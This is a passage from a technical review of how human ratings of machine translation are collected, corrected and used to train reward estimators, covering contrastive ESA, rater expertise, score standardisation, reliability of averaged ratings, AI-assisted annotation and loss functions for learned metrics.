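A rater who sees one translation at a time has to remember how strictly they scored earlier ones. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) puts several translations of a document side by side. The rater marks the errors in each translation and scores it in steps of five points, using a scale that describes what each range of scores means. Because the scores are absolute, organisers can average them without correcting for which systems appeared together. The rater also reads the source only once for several translations, and noticing an error in one may help them spot the same error in another.

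Professional translators tested the protocol on 97 English segments, each with nine machine translations and one human translation into Japanese. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per translated segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Raters did not become more consistent with themselves. When they rated the same translation again, their two scores differed by 9.7 points with one translation on the screen and by 10.5 with three, a change well within the margin of error.

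The evidence for showing raters exactly three translations at once is weak. Raters differed by 19.0 points when they saw two or four, and there is no obvious reason why three should be better than both.

The comparison above used the new instructions and scale even when raters saw only one translation. Zouhar and colleagues compared the new instructions and scale with ordinary ESA in a smaller test with different raters. Disagreement fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, almost as much as it did from showing three translations, but the time per segment rose from 151 to 167 seconds. Clear descriptions of what the scores mean may therefore be about as useful as showing translations side by side.

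It is less clear that the ratings became more accurate. Raters marked fewer errors per segment with three translations on the screen (1.5) than with one (1.9), although they should mark more if an error in one translation helps them notice errors in the others. The average score rose from about 73 to 77, and the average gap between the scores of translations on different screens shrank from 22.2 to 17.8 points. When all scores bunch together, two raters' scores for the same translation will also be closer, even if the raters agree no better about which translations are good. α corrects for this, but Zouhar and colleagues report only differences in points, and they see the smaller gaps as a sign of greater consistency. Their view has some support, because rankings based on part of the data matched the full ranking slightly better with three translations than with one (0.813 against 0.802),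 which bunching alone would not explain.

A translation's score fell by about half a point on average when a stronger translation appeared on the same screen, too little to matter next to differences of 17 points between raters.

Song and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried MQM with two translations side by side. According to Almaghout and colleagues, raters then agreed more about which translation was better, marked errors more consistently and more reliably recognised when two translations were equally good. Zouhar and colleagues doubt that this version can handle more than two documents at a time. Comparing translations seems to help when raters also have to mark the errors, but the students in 2018, who only had to choose the better translation, agreed with each other no more than those who gave stars.

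Organisers also have to decide how much text each rating should cover. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), ten professional translators used ESA to rate English–Korean translations in three set-ups. Of the three, rating whole documents gave the highest agreement (α) per document but the lowest per segment. Segment-by-segment scores explained only 20% of the variation in the document ratings. Whole-document ratings may therefore be a poor choice for an estimator that has to score single segments.

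### Crowd workers, users or professionals

The professionals in the 2021 study differed from WMT's raters in both expertise and method, so the different ranking could have come from either. To separate the two, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a second group of professionals score the translations from 0 to 6, without marking errors. These are the results for English–German:

| Translation | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM (lower is better) |
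|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd's averages span less than half a point, while the professionals' span 1.84 points on the same scale. The crowd workers probably overlooked errors that the professionals noticed. Random noise would not explain the crowd's narrower range, because it cancels out over more than a thousand segments.

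The scores for the paraphrased translation show a systematic preference. Linguists had rewritten a human translation as freely as they could without changing its meaning. The crowd scored it below the best machine translation, and WMT's raters placed it last of ten, but both groups of professionals placed it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. An estimator trained on the crowd's scores would learn the same preference, and a translation system trained with that estimator would presumably become more literal.

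For Chinese–English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first, narrowly ahead of the better of two human translations. The professionals ranked both human translations clearly ahead of all the machines, whether they gave scores or marked errors (MQM). The two groups of professionals ranked the systems in almost the same order in both language pairs, so most of the difference between the professionals' ranking and the crowd's came from who the raters were. The protocol mattered more for single segments, where Kendall's τ between the professionals' scores and their MQM results was only about 0.5.

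Professional raters also differ in how strictly they score. Six of them rated the Chinese–English translations with MQM, and each scored about the same number of segments from every system. The strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a dependable ranking requires about 950 MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English. They recommend using the same documents for every system and taking a few sentences from many documents instead of long stretches from a few.

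Ordinary users rate for free, but they have no training or instructions, and little reason to be careful. Kreutzer's eBay ratings worked no better than shuffled ones. This is only one case, but it suggests that a large number of free ratings may not make up for their low quality.

At the other extreme, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave highly qualified raters as much time as they needed. The raters were 13 professional translators who had passed editing tests and interviews. They rated eight Russian translations of each of 497 English segments from WMT's 2024 competition. Under this protocol, RATE, a rater assigns each error to one of eleven categories, grades its severity from 1 to 5, and then gives separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

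The RATE raters marked 4.66 errors per segment, while WMT's ESA raters had marked 0.65 per segment in the same translations. WMT's raters had caught 21% of the errors that the RATE raters marked. That figure is inflated, because the calculation counts WMT's raters as having caught everything wherever the RATE raters found nothing.

RATE raters took a median of 6.3 minutes per translated segment, compared with 34 seconds for ESA in the 2024 English–German test. To see how much the protocol mattered, Popov and colleagues also had in-house raters use ESA. These raters all had verified, advanced English but did not need a translation degree. They took 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34 errors per segment, about five times as many errors as WMT's raters marked with the same protocol. Popov and colleagues infer that the choice of raters may matter more than the protocol.

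Their experiment does not isolate rater skill, because the in-house raters differed from the RATE raters in protocol as well as expertise. The in-house raters spent longer on each translation, had extra examples of errors, and saw all eight translations together. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison would have the same people use every protocol, which they could not afford.

Other studies also suggest that raters matter at least as much as the protocol. The studies below use different languages and texts, and some of the times are medians and others are means, so only large differences are informative.

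| Study | Protocol | Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kocmi and colleagues | MQM | 1 | 49 | 0.5 |
| Kocmi and colleagues, two groups | ESA | 1 | 34 | 0.5 and 1.0 |
| Zouhar and colleagues, small test | ESA | 1 | 151 | 2.8 |
| Zouhar and colleagues, small test | Contrastive ESA | 1 | 167 | 3.5 |
| Zouhar and colleagues, main test | Contrastive ESA | 1 | 78 | 1.9 |
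| Zouhar and colleagues, main test | Contrastive ESA | 3 | 54 | 1.5 |
| Popov and colleagues, in-house raters | ESA | 8 | 148 | 3.3 |
| Popov and colleagues, experts | RATE | 8 | 379 | 4.7 |

Raters using ordinary ESA took from 34 to 151 seconds. Zouhar's two groups used contrastive ESA with one translation on the screen, and one group took more than twice as long as the other. Raters who spent more time generally marked more errors.

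Raters who mark more errors are not necessarily more accurate. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in these translations, and a rater with unlimited time may start to mark matters of taste. The RATE raters marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house group had found, and either missed or rejected the rest. But hasty raters certainly miss real errors. In the 2024 test, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, and ESA raters left 44% of these passages unmarked.

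Raters can agree and still miss errors. Popov and colleagues found a 59% overlap between the errors that different in-house raters marked, which they call reasonably good. Yet the same group caught only 52% of the errors that the experts marked. Measures of agreement cannot detect errors that everyone in a group misses. Checking for such misses requires planted errors or a second set of ratings by more careful people.

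RATE's separate scores for accuracy and fluency also show a difference that a single score would hide. The best machine translation scored higher than the human reference on accuracy (83.7 against 80.8) but lower on fluency (84.1 against 87.1), so their averages were almost identical. Two raters who noticed the same faults could therefore disagree about which translation is better because one cares more about accuracy and the other about fluency.

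### What WMT collected in 2026

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system in that year's competition except obviously broken ones. According to WMT, the raters used contrastive ESA. To keep rating this many systems affordable, WMT announced that it would sample weaker systems less and less as the ratings came in. This sampling concentrates the ratings on stronger systems, which are the hardest to tell apart. As a result, good translations are overrepresented in the data, and an estimator trained on it will have relatively few bad ones to learn from.

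*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes the released ratings, which comprise 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors from 383 raters and 48 systems. The busiest rater supplied only 3.8% of the ratings, so one person's habits cannot dominate them. Raters marked about half of the errors as major and half as minor, and did not assign error categories.

Even with this much data, results can depend on how one averages them. Each transcript of a spoken recording is a single segment, while a software document can contain up to 37. Kanojia and colleagues entered their own system, which did badly on speech. It ranked 13th of 44 when they averaged over segments, and 20th when they averaged within each document first.

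Only 19.2% of the combinations of segment and system have more than one rating. For ranking systems, this is a sensible use of money, because rating a new segment adds more information than rating an old one again. For training an estimator, however, about four fifths of the examples would have only one rater's score. Such scores are noisy. In the contrastive ESA test, two professionals differed by an average of 17 points out of 100, even with three translations on the screen.

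## Correcting and combining unreliable ratings

When two professionals score the same translation 17 points apart, the gap can have several causes, and some are easier to correct than others. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat any judgement that a person gives as a sum:

rating = deserved score + item error + rater tendency + passing noise

Item error comes from the item being rated, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads everyone. A rater tendency is a stable trait of the person rating, such as strictness or a gap in medical knowledge. Passing noise, such as tiredness or distraction, makes the same person answer differently from one day to the next. Chew and colleagues found all three in a dataset where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They did not test translation ratings, but the same division helps show which correction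 works on which error.

### Putting strict and lenient raters on one scale

Standardising replaces each score with its distance from the rater's own average, measured in that rater's standard deviations:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the score, m is the average of all the rater's scores, and s is their standard deviation. In the earlier example, one rater gave four translations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous rater gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their averages are 2.5 and 3.5, and both standard deviations are 1.29. The first translation therefore gets (1 − 2.5)/1.29 = −1.16 from one rater and (2 − 3.5)/1.29 = −1.16 from the other. The remaining scores match too, so the observed disagreement drops to 0 and α rises from 0.71 to 1. The erratic rater, who gave 2, 1, 4 and 3, has the same average and standard deviation as the first rater, so standardising doesn't bring their scores closer together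 and α stays at 0.65.

The formula assumes that the raters saw translations of similar quality. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, shows what happens when they didn't. Suppose a rater scores four sentences and gives one of them 50. If the other scores are 25, 50 and 75, the 50 becomes a z-score of 0. If they are 0, 25 and 75, it becomes 0.39, and if they are 25, 75 and 100, it becomes −0.39. The formula adjusts low scores as if the rater were strict, but the rater may have had bad translations to score.

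This happened at WMT. In 2018, raters scored single sentences in random order, and nearly every batch included every system. From 2019, many raters scored sentences within whole documents, and a batch of about 100 segments often couldn't include every system. Knowles took 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020, deleted the scores of the human translations and standardised the remaining scores again. If standardising corrected only for differences between raters, the other systems would have kept their order. Their order changed in 4 of the 21 rankings based on single sentences and in 18 of the 25 based on documents.

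Most of these changes were swaps between systems of similar quality, but some were larger. In the English–German ranking for 2020, Knowles lowered only the scores of the human translations. A system called AFRL came out significantly better than one called PROMT when she divided those scores by 1.5, but AFRL came out significantly worse when she divided them by 2.

The students in the 2018 experiment all rated the same translations, so standardising their scores was safe. Where that is too expensive, raters can at least share a sample. In 2022, WMT had every rater for certain language pairs score the same set of up to 100 segments in addition to their own batches. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, propose calculating each rater's average and standard deviation from this shared set, because any differences on the same segments must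 come from the raters. The shared set is a smaller part of the work for raters who score more. The median English–Chinese rater scored 3,600 further segments, but the median English–Japanese rater scored only 800.

The shared sets also showed differences between raters that standardising can't fix, because it shifts and stretches a rater's scores without changing their pattern. Many raters used much of the 0–100 scale, but one English–Japanese rater put 98 of 100 scores into three narrow bands near marks on the slider, and another rater used only scores from 83 to 87. The second rater's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so standardising turns a one-point difference, which can be as little as six pixels on the screen, into 1.3 standard deviations. For a rater whose standard deviation is 20, the same standardised difference takes 26 points.

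Standardising also does not change how a rater ranks the translations, as long as it uses one average and one standard deviation for all of that rater's scores. It therefore cannot resolve disagreements between raters about which translations are better. On the shared sets, the median rank correlation between two raters ranged from 0.14 for English–Chinese to 0.48 for English–Czech, and some pairs of raters had a negative correlation.

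### Dropping raters and disputed translations

Raters who contradict themselves add noise, so it seems sensible to leave them out, as the 2018 experiment did. Knowles and Lo consider it possible but risky to use a shared set to keep only raters who agree with each other instead. The best translation in one dialect may be wrong in another, so filtering by agreement would remove speakers of the less common dialect.

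Removing raters who disagree with the majority could remove the most careful ones. Popov and colleagues' in-house raters marked far more errors than WMT's raters. If one of them had joined WMT's group, their scores would probably have agreed poorly with everyone else's. Self-agreement is a safer criterion because it doesn't depend on the majority, but it can miss a rater who ignores the source and consistently judges only fluency.

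Kreutzer and colleagues also tried dropping up to 30% of the translations, choosing those with the widest spread of scores. Such a filter tends to remove translations that are mediocre, or fluent with something missing, and to leave mostly obvious successes and failures. The estimator would then be trained on few of the difficult cases, which become more common as systems improve.

Disagreement may also reflect different standards. Suppose half the raters give a fluent but incomplete translation five stars and the other half give it one. The average is three, the same as for a clumsy but complete translation that everyone gives three. Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one true answer from tasks where each rater has their own true answer, and offer a test for which description better fits a dataset. Averaging suits the first kind of task. In translation, a wrong number is an error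 for every reader, but the right balance between accuracy and fluency depends on who will read the text.

### Averaging several ratings

If raters make independent errors, averaging their scores shrinks the errors and leaves the real differences between translations. Suppose that real differences account for a share ρ of the variance in single ratings and errors account for the remaining 1 − ρ. Averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k. The share of real differences in the averages is then ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which simplifies to

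reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. Testers use it to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes with more questions. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) applies the same idea to data from several people, and its subtitle calls k-rater reliability the correct unit of reliability for aggregated ratings. The paper distinguishes α, which describes single raters, from the reliability of averaged ratings, which matters for an estimator trained on those averages.

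Kreutzer and colleagues report only α for single raters. Putting their values into the formula in place of ρ gives a rough estimate for the averages:

| Star ratings from 2018, standardised | α between single raters | Ratings averaged | Estimated reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Any three raters | 0.28 | 3 | 0.54 |
| Any eight raters | 0.28 | 8 | 0.76 |
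| All sixteen raters | 0.28 | 16 | 0.86 |
| The eight most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 8 | 0.89 |

A reliability of about 0.86 would explain why the estimator could learn from raters with an α of only 0.28. Filtering raised the reliability only to 0.89, which would explain why it hardly helped. For preferences, the same calculation gives about 0.8 for all fourteen raters and 0.76 for the five most self-consistent ones. That drop would fit the slightly weaker correlation after filtering, although the correlation changed too little to prove anything.

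The estimates are approximate because they treat α as the reliability of one rating and assume that all raters are about equally reliable, that each rated every translation, and that their errors are independent. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If several students overlook the same omission, the formula counts their shared mistake as a real difference between translations. A figure of 0.86 therefore means that another sixteen students like these would produce similar averages, not that the averages are 86% correct.

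Having too few raters per translation is a bigger problem than a low α. With an α of 0.28, it takes six ratings per translation for the average to reach a reliability of 0.667, and eleven to reach 0.8. The eBay users gave 148,000 ratings to about 70,000 translated product titles, or about two each. Even if these users had been as reliable as the students, which is unlikely, the average of two ratings would have had a reliability of only 0.44.

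### Deciding who rates what

Organisers can prevent some errors by choosing which translations each rater scores. If a lenient rater adds ten points to everything, a system whose translations mostly go to that rater will look too good. But if the same rater scores every system's translation of a text, all of them gain ten points and the differences between them stay correct. Freitag and colleagues recommended assigning translations this way where possible.

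*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured how much it helps. Professional translators used MQM to mark errors in translations of 181 documents, by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese. The same three people rated every system's translation of a given document, so Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller evaluations by choosing which of the three ratings to use. For each pair of simulated evaluations, they checked whether every significant difference between systems in one also appeared, in the same direction, in the other. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs that pass this test.

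Giving each rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled this probability for English–German, compared with assigning translations without such a rule. Giving each rater the same number of translations from each system, but of different documents, helped less. This balances out how strict raters are overall, but not how strict they are about particular kinds of text.

Knowles and Lo reject this arrangement because raters would tire of reading the same sentence repeatedly. The professionals in Riley's study did manage up to 15 versions of each document, but it is unclear whether they became less careful as they went. Crowd workers might well become less careful.

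Standardising improved stability most when the assignment was poor, which seems to contradict Knowles's warning. The amount of data probably explains the difference. Even under random assignment, each of Riley's raters rated hundreds of translations from all the systems, so their averages were comparable. Knowles studied batches of about 100 segments, where chance could easily give one rater better translations than another.

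Assigning all translations of the same source to one rater makes comparisons between them fairer, but the scores a reward estimator learns from will still differ between documents if one rater is strict and another lenient. Standardising each rater's scores can correct this, and is safer here because every rater has seen the same systems. Differences in difficulty between documents can still distort the standardised scores.

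Riley and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, rating each translation once gave more stable rankings of translation systems than rating half as many documents twice. This does not establish how many ratings per translation a reward estimator needs.

### Having someone check the marks

After one rater marks the errors in a translation, a second can correct those marks. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this on news translations from WMT's 2023 competition, using 100 English–German segments translated by 13 systems and 247 Chinese–English segments translated by 16. Three professionals first marked the errors in each translation independently. One later revised their own marks, while the other two revised each other's. Two of the three also revised marks from two automatic systems, one based on GPT-4 and one on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Nobody told the raters where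 the earlier marks came from.

| What English–German raters did with earlier marks | Their own | Another rater's | An automatic system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 83% | 67% | 48% |
| Changed | 6% | 12% | 28% |
| Deleted | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| New marks, relative to the number of earlier ones | 41% | 55% | 202% |

Even raters who revised their own work found many errors they had missed the first time, and they added more marks than they removed. Averaging ratings does not recover missed errors. Suppose each rater independently notices each error with a probability of one half. The average penalty from a hundred raters will be very stable, but only half as large as it should be. If a second rater instead adds to the first rater's marks, the pair will find three quarters of the errors.

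To see whether the revised ratings were better, Riley and colleagues checked how often two sets of ratings agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. For English–German, two raters' unrevised ratings had an agreement of 0.572. Agreement rose to 0.659 when one set came from a rater who had revised their own marks and the other from a second rater whose marks a third had revised. For Chinese–English, it rose from 0.526 to at most 0.573. No one contributed to both sets, so the increase can't come from raters copying the marks they were checking. But revised ratings take more work, and the experiment did not compare them with the average of two independent ratings.

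Raters may also accept error marks that they should reject. The researchers took one document per language pair and marked random words as major errors where none of the three raters had found an error. Raters checking the marks left 13% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. A few raters account for much of this. The median English–German rater kept 13.5%, but one kept 79%. Planting a few false marks would therefore help identify raters who don't check properly, without relying on their agreement with other raters.

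### Letting a machine mark the errors first

If a machine marks the errors first, one person can do the second pass. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) added machine marking to ESA in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. GEMBA, a program that prompts GPT-4, marked possible errors in English–German translations. Professional translators then corrected the marks and scored each segment from 0 to 100.

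| | ESA | ESA with AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Rank correlation between raters' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Rank correlation of raters with themselves after two months | 0.222 | 0.486 |

Higher agreement is hard to interpret because both raters started from the same marks. If both accept a false error, or overlook one that GPT-4 missed, they will agree but both be wrong. Averaging reduces independent errors, but AI assistance can turn them into shared errors that averaging leaves in place. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem for scores computed from the marks, where the correlation between raters rose from 0.327 to 0.671. They put more trust in the scores that raters chose themselves. Those scores also correlated more closely with WMT's earlier MQM ratings than ordinary ESA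 scores did, which suggests that the improvement was partly real.

The direct tests for deference gave mixed results. The researchers garbled some translations and made sure the AI did not mark the garbled parts. Raters with AI marks noticed 71% of these passages, compared with 56% for raters without them, so the marks did not stop people from reading. But raters with AI marks scored the garbled version below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for raters without AI. Raters also made as many corrections at the end of the task as at the beginning, which rules out growing deference, though they may have deferred from the start.

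When GEMBA found no errors in a segment, raters added none in 88% of cases. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that GEMBA misses little, and suggest skipping such segments to save almost a quarter of the budget. But raters deferring to GEMBA would explain the result equally well. In the re-annotation experiment, where GEMBA was one of the two automatic systems, professionals added about twice as many errors as the systems had marked. Unassisted, they had found 2.7 times as many as the systems, whereas the unassisted ESA raters had found fewer than a third as many as GEMBA. AI marks may therefore help hasty raters more than careful ones.

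Newer models would presumably find more errors than GPT-4 did, but minor errors were still hard to find for the four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested in 2026, none of which was among the strongest available. On WMT's 2023 data, the F1 for minor errors between a model and a person was at most 0.17, about half the F1 between two people. Raters would also have more reason to trust a better assistant, so they might be less likely to catch the errors it still missed.

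People may defer to an AI more when correcting it takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked emissions data that an AI had extracted from tables. They missed more of the AI's mistakes when they had to enter the correct value for each entry they rejected. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Corrections also took extra work in the ESA tool, where raters had to delete a misplaced mark and make a new one to move it. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling raters to leave approximately correct marks as they are.

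GEMBA, which uses GPT-4, may also favour translations from systems based on the same model. It ranked one such system first, and so did the raters who worked from its marks. Zouhar and colleagues warn against using such ratings to test automatic metrics, because the ratings are biased towards the metric that supplied the marks. Training a reward estimator on them raises the same problem, since the estimator would learn some of GPT-4's judgements as if they were human.

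### Errors that all raters share

Suppose a group of raters overrates fluent translations with missing content by 10 points on average, and individual errors around this average are independent with a standard deviation of 20. The typical (root-mean-square) error of an average over k ratings is then √(10² + 20²/k), which is 22 points for one rating, 11 for sixteen and 10 for a thousand. Adding ratings beyond sixteen can reduce the error by only about 1 point, although reliability calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula would keep rising towards 1.

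Standardising does not correct this error either, because it subtracts a rater's overall average and the error affects only some translations. Dropping inconsistent raters does not remove it, and dropping those who disagree with the majority makes it worse, because the dissenters are the people who noticed the missing content. In Freitag and colleagues' study, it took ratings from professionals to reveal the crowd workers' preference for literal translations. A few hundred ratings from people with more expertise, more time or more of the surrounding text can reveal more about a shared error than thousands more from the original group.

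## Training an estimator on ratings that disagree

When ten raters disagree about a translation, a reward estimator still has to give it one score. That score depends on the loss, the number that training tries to minimize. Most estimators use one of two losses or a mixture of them. Kreutzer and colleagues tried both in 2018, one for star ratings and the other for preferences.

### Squared error and the Bradley–Terry model

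The loss for absolute ratings is the squared difference between rating and prediction, averaged over n ratings:

loss = (1/n) × Σ (rating − prediction)²

Suppose three raters give a translation 40, 60 and 80. Predicting 60 gives an average squared error of 267, and predicting 70 gives 367. For any prediction, the average squared error is 267 plus the squared distance from 60, so the best prediction is 60, the raters' mean. Disagreement increases the loss without changing the best prediction, but an error that all the raters share changes the best prediction because it shifts the mean.

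For preferences, the usual choice is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The estimator gives each of the two translations a score. If d is the first score minus the second, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first translation is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a difference of 0.5 gives 62%. The loss compares P with q, the share of raters who actually preferred the first translation:

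loss = −[q × ln P + (1 − q) × ln(1 − P)]

If 7 of 10 raters preferred the first translation, and the estimator puts the probability P of that preference at 62%, the loss is −[0.7 × ln 0.62 + 0.3 × ln 0.38], or about 0.62. Training will then widen the gap between the scores, because the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 when P is 70%, at a difference of 0.85. Because three raters disagreed, a gap wider than that would raise the loss. If all ten had preferred the first translation, a wider gap would always lower it.

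Random votes pull q towards one half. If 90% of careful raters would choose the first translation but one vote in five is random, q drops to 82% and the best difference shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but the order of the two translations stays the same.

Preferences also remove the effect of leniency, since a strict rater who would give two translations two and three stars prefers the same one as a generous rater who would give them four and five. But preferences don't record how much better the preferred translation is. The share of votes is a poor substitute, because ten raters may all vote against a translation for a missing full stop, just as they would for a reversed meaning.

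Whether an estimator should learn from the order of the ratings instead of the scores depends on how the raters disagree. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) reports Krippendorff's α for both the scores and their relative order. For grammaticality, α rises from 0.18 to 0.41 when only the order counts, which suggests that raters mostly differed in how they used the scale. For translation quality, α falls from 0.79 to 0.51. Those raters agreed more about the scores than about the order, so an estimator that learned only from the order would have lost information they agreed on.

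Squared error has its own weakness when most scores are similar. Suppose nine translations in ten deserve 90, the tenth deserves 30, and the estimator can't yet tell them apart. It minimizes squared error by predicting 84 for all of them, which is 6 points too low for the good translations but 54 points too high for the bad one, the one a translation system most needs to avoid. Work outside translation describes the same problem. According to *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022), a model can keep its error low by always predicting the frequent values, and *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (2024) argues that training steers a model towards the range with the most examples. WMT's 2026 ratings have this kind of imbalance because they concentrate on the stronger systems.

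### From 800 translations to two decades of ratings

The 2018 estimator was a small network trained on human ratings of 800 translations. Its successors start from a large language model already trained on text in many languages, and then train on ratings that WMT has published. For its 2026 evaluation task, WMT offered entrants rankings from 2008 to 2015, plain scores from 2016 to 2022, MQM ratings from 2020 to 2024 and ESA ratings from 2025. Models trained this way are called learned metrics because they are mainly used to compare translation systems. Those that need no reference translation can also serve as reward estimators.

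COMET is one of the best-known families of estimators. Its models use XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to read the source, the translation and a reference, and they are trained to predict the human score by minimizing squared error. Version 1.0 was trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. COMET-22, which has half a billion parameters, was still one of WMT's baselines in 2026. The largest version of its successor, xCOMET, has about 11 billion parameters and was also trained to mark errors, using MQM ratings. Its counterpart COMETKiwi-XXL needs no reference. Researchers were still using both xCOMET and COMETKiwi in September 2026, for example in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*.

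Google's MetricX also predicts scores. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, built the newest version on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters. They trained it in two stages. The first uses plain scores from 0 to 100, collected from mostly non-expert raters between 2015 and 2023 for nearly 50 language pairs. They standardised these scores, averaged them per segment and left out the 2021 translations into English because the ratings were of such poor quality. The second stage mixes the same scores, unstandardised, in equal parts with MQM ratings by professionals from 2020 to 2023.

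A label in the input specifies which kind of score to predict, so the model doesn't have to compromise between the habits of two groups of raters. Juraska and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the model ordered two English–German translations the same way MQM raters did. Training on the non-expert scores alone gave 50.4%, training on MQM alone or on a mix of the two gave 54.7%, and the two-stage recipe gave 55.7%. On ESA ratings, the mix did slightly better than either source alone. The small differences are uncertain because they had the resources for only one training run per recipe, but adding a large body of less careful ratings at least did no harm.

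They also added artificial examples of faults that are rare in WMT's data, such as translations that leave something out or are fluent but unrelated to the source. This counters the drift towards the centre.

### Scores or pairs

Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, argue that regression is the wrong way to use such ratings. Even MQM raters agree poorly on single translations, with a Kendall's τ typically between 0.2 and 0.45, so a model that tries to match their exact scores has an unstable target. ReMedy learns which of two translations of the same source is better. Its loss is a variant of Bradley–Terry:

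loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(d − m))]

Here d is the estimated difference between the better and the worse translation, and m, the margin, is the difference between their human scores. An estimated difference of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47 with a margin of 0. With a margin of 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69, the same as for giving each translation a 50% chance of being better. To keep the loss equally low, the estimator therefore has to separate two translations further when their human scores are further apart.

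In the first version, which had no margin, scores kept climbing during training, whatever the input, to an average of 17. Tan and Monz attribute this to the loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores and so doesn't change when both rise by the same amount. The labels probably contributed too. Each pair is labeled with a single winner, as if the vote had been unanimous, so a wider gap between the scores always lowers the loss. A penalty on scores above 3 or below −3 brought the average down to 1.3 and raised accuracy against human ratings by 7 percentage points. Vote shares like those of 2018 would also have limited the gaps, but they require several ratings per translation, which WMT rarely has.

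ReMedy tests a training loss and provides little evidence about whether to ask raters for pairwise comparisons, because no rater compared translations. Tan and Monz made the pairs by subtracting one absolute score from another. A rater's leniency cancels in such a pair only if the same person scored both translations.

Tan and Monz make one fairly direct test of the loss, comparing a small ReMedy model with COMET-22, which starts from the same version of XLM-R. ReMedy's accuracy was 0.9 points higher at ordering single translations and about 3 points higher at ordering whole systems. But the two models may have learned from different ratings. Tan and Monz describe training on expert and crowd ratings, while the COMET model is labeled DA, for direct assessment, WMT's name for plain scores.

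In 2018, the estimator trained on scores did better than the one trained on preferences, perhaps partly because two translations per source give two scores but only one pair. If ten systems translate the same source, their ten scores give 45 pairs. These pairs add no information to the scores, but the preference estimator then has more training examples than the score estimator.

The 2018 test also favoured scores over pairwise comparisons. When the two translations in each pair share a source, an estimator can add any amount to its estimates for all translations of that source without changing the loss. It may rank the translations of each sentence perfectly and still fail to rank a good translation of one sentence above a mediocre translation of another. Kreutzer and colleagues tested their estimators by ranking translations of many sources in one list, where such offsets distort the order.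 The offsets could also have hurt the translation system, because every sample for a source with a high offset would have received a high estimated reward.

Later in 2025, Tan's group combined both kinds of signal. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, trained a language model that writes a short analysis of two translations and then gives each a score from 0 to 100. It learns by reinforcement, with the reward

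reward = R × (1 − β × ψ)

R is 1 if the model's scores put the two translations in the same order as the human scores, and 0 otherwise. ψ measures how far the model's scores are from the human scores, and β sets its weight. An error of e points has a penalty of e²/50 up to five points and e/5 − 0.5 beyond that, and ψ is the average penalty for the two translations. The penalty for large errors grows linearly rather than quadratically, which keeps a single outlying human rating from dominating.

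For example, if the human scores are 80 and 60 and the model gives 78 and 70, the order is right and the errors are 2 and 10 points. The penalties are 0.08 and 1.5, so ψ is 0.79. With a β of 0.1, the reward would be 0.92. If the model gives 69 and 70 instead, the reward is 0 because the order is wrong.

This design addresses the complaint that preferences ignore the size of quality differences, but it still relies heavily on the order of the human scores. Tan and colleagues built about 60,000 pairs from WMT's 2020 MQM ratings and dropped only exact ties. In MQM, one extra minor error can decide the order, and a second rater may well not have marked that error. The model then loses its entire reward for getting a nearly random order wrong. In such cases, ReMedy's margin at least requires only a small gap.

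### How much comes from pretraining

The choice between scores and pairs seems to matter less than the underlying language model. Tan and Monz trained versions of ReMedy from language models of different sizes. Moving from half a billion parameters to nine billion, in a newer model family, raised accuracy on single translations from 55.4% to 58.9%, about four times the gain over COMET-22. A MetricX model with 13 billion parameters, trained on scores, reached 58.8% on the same data.

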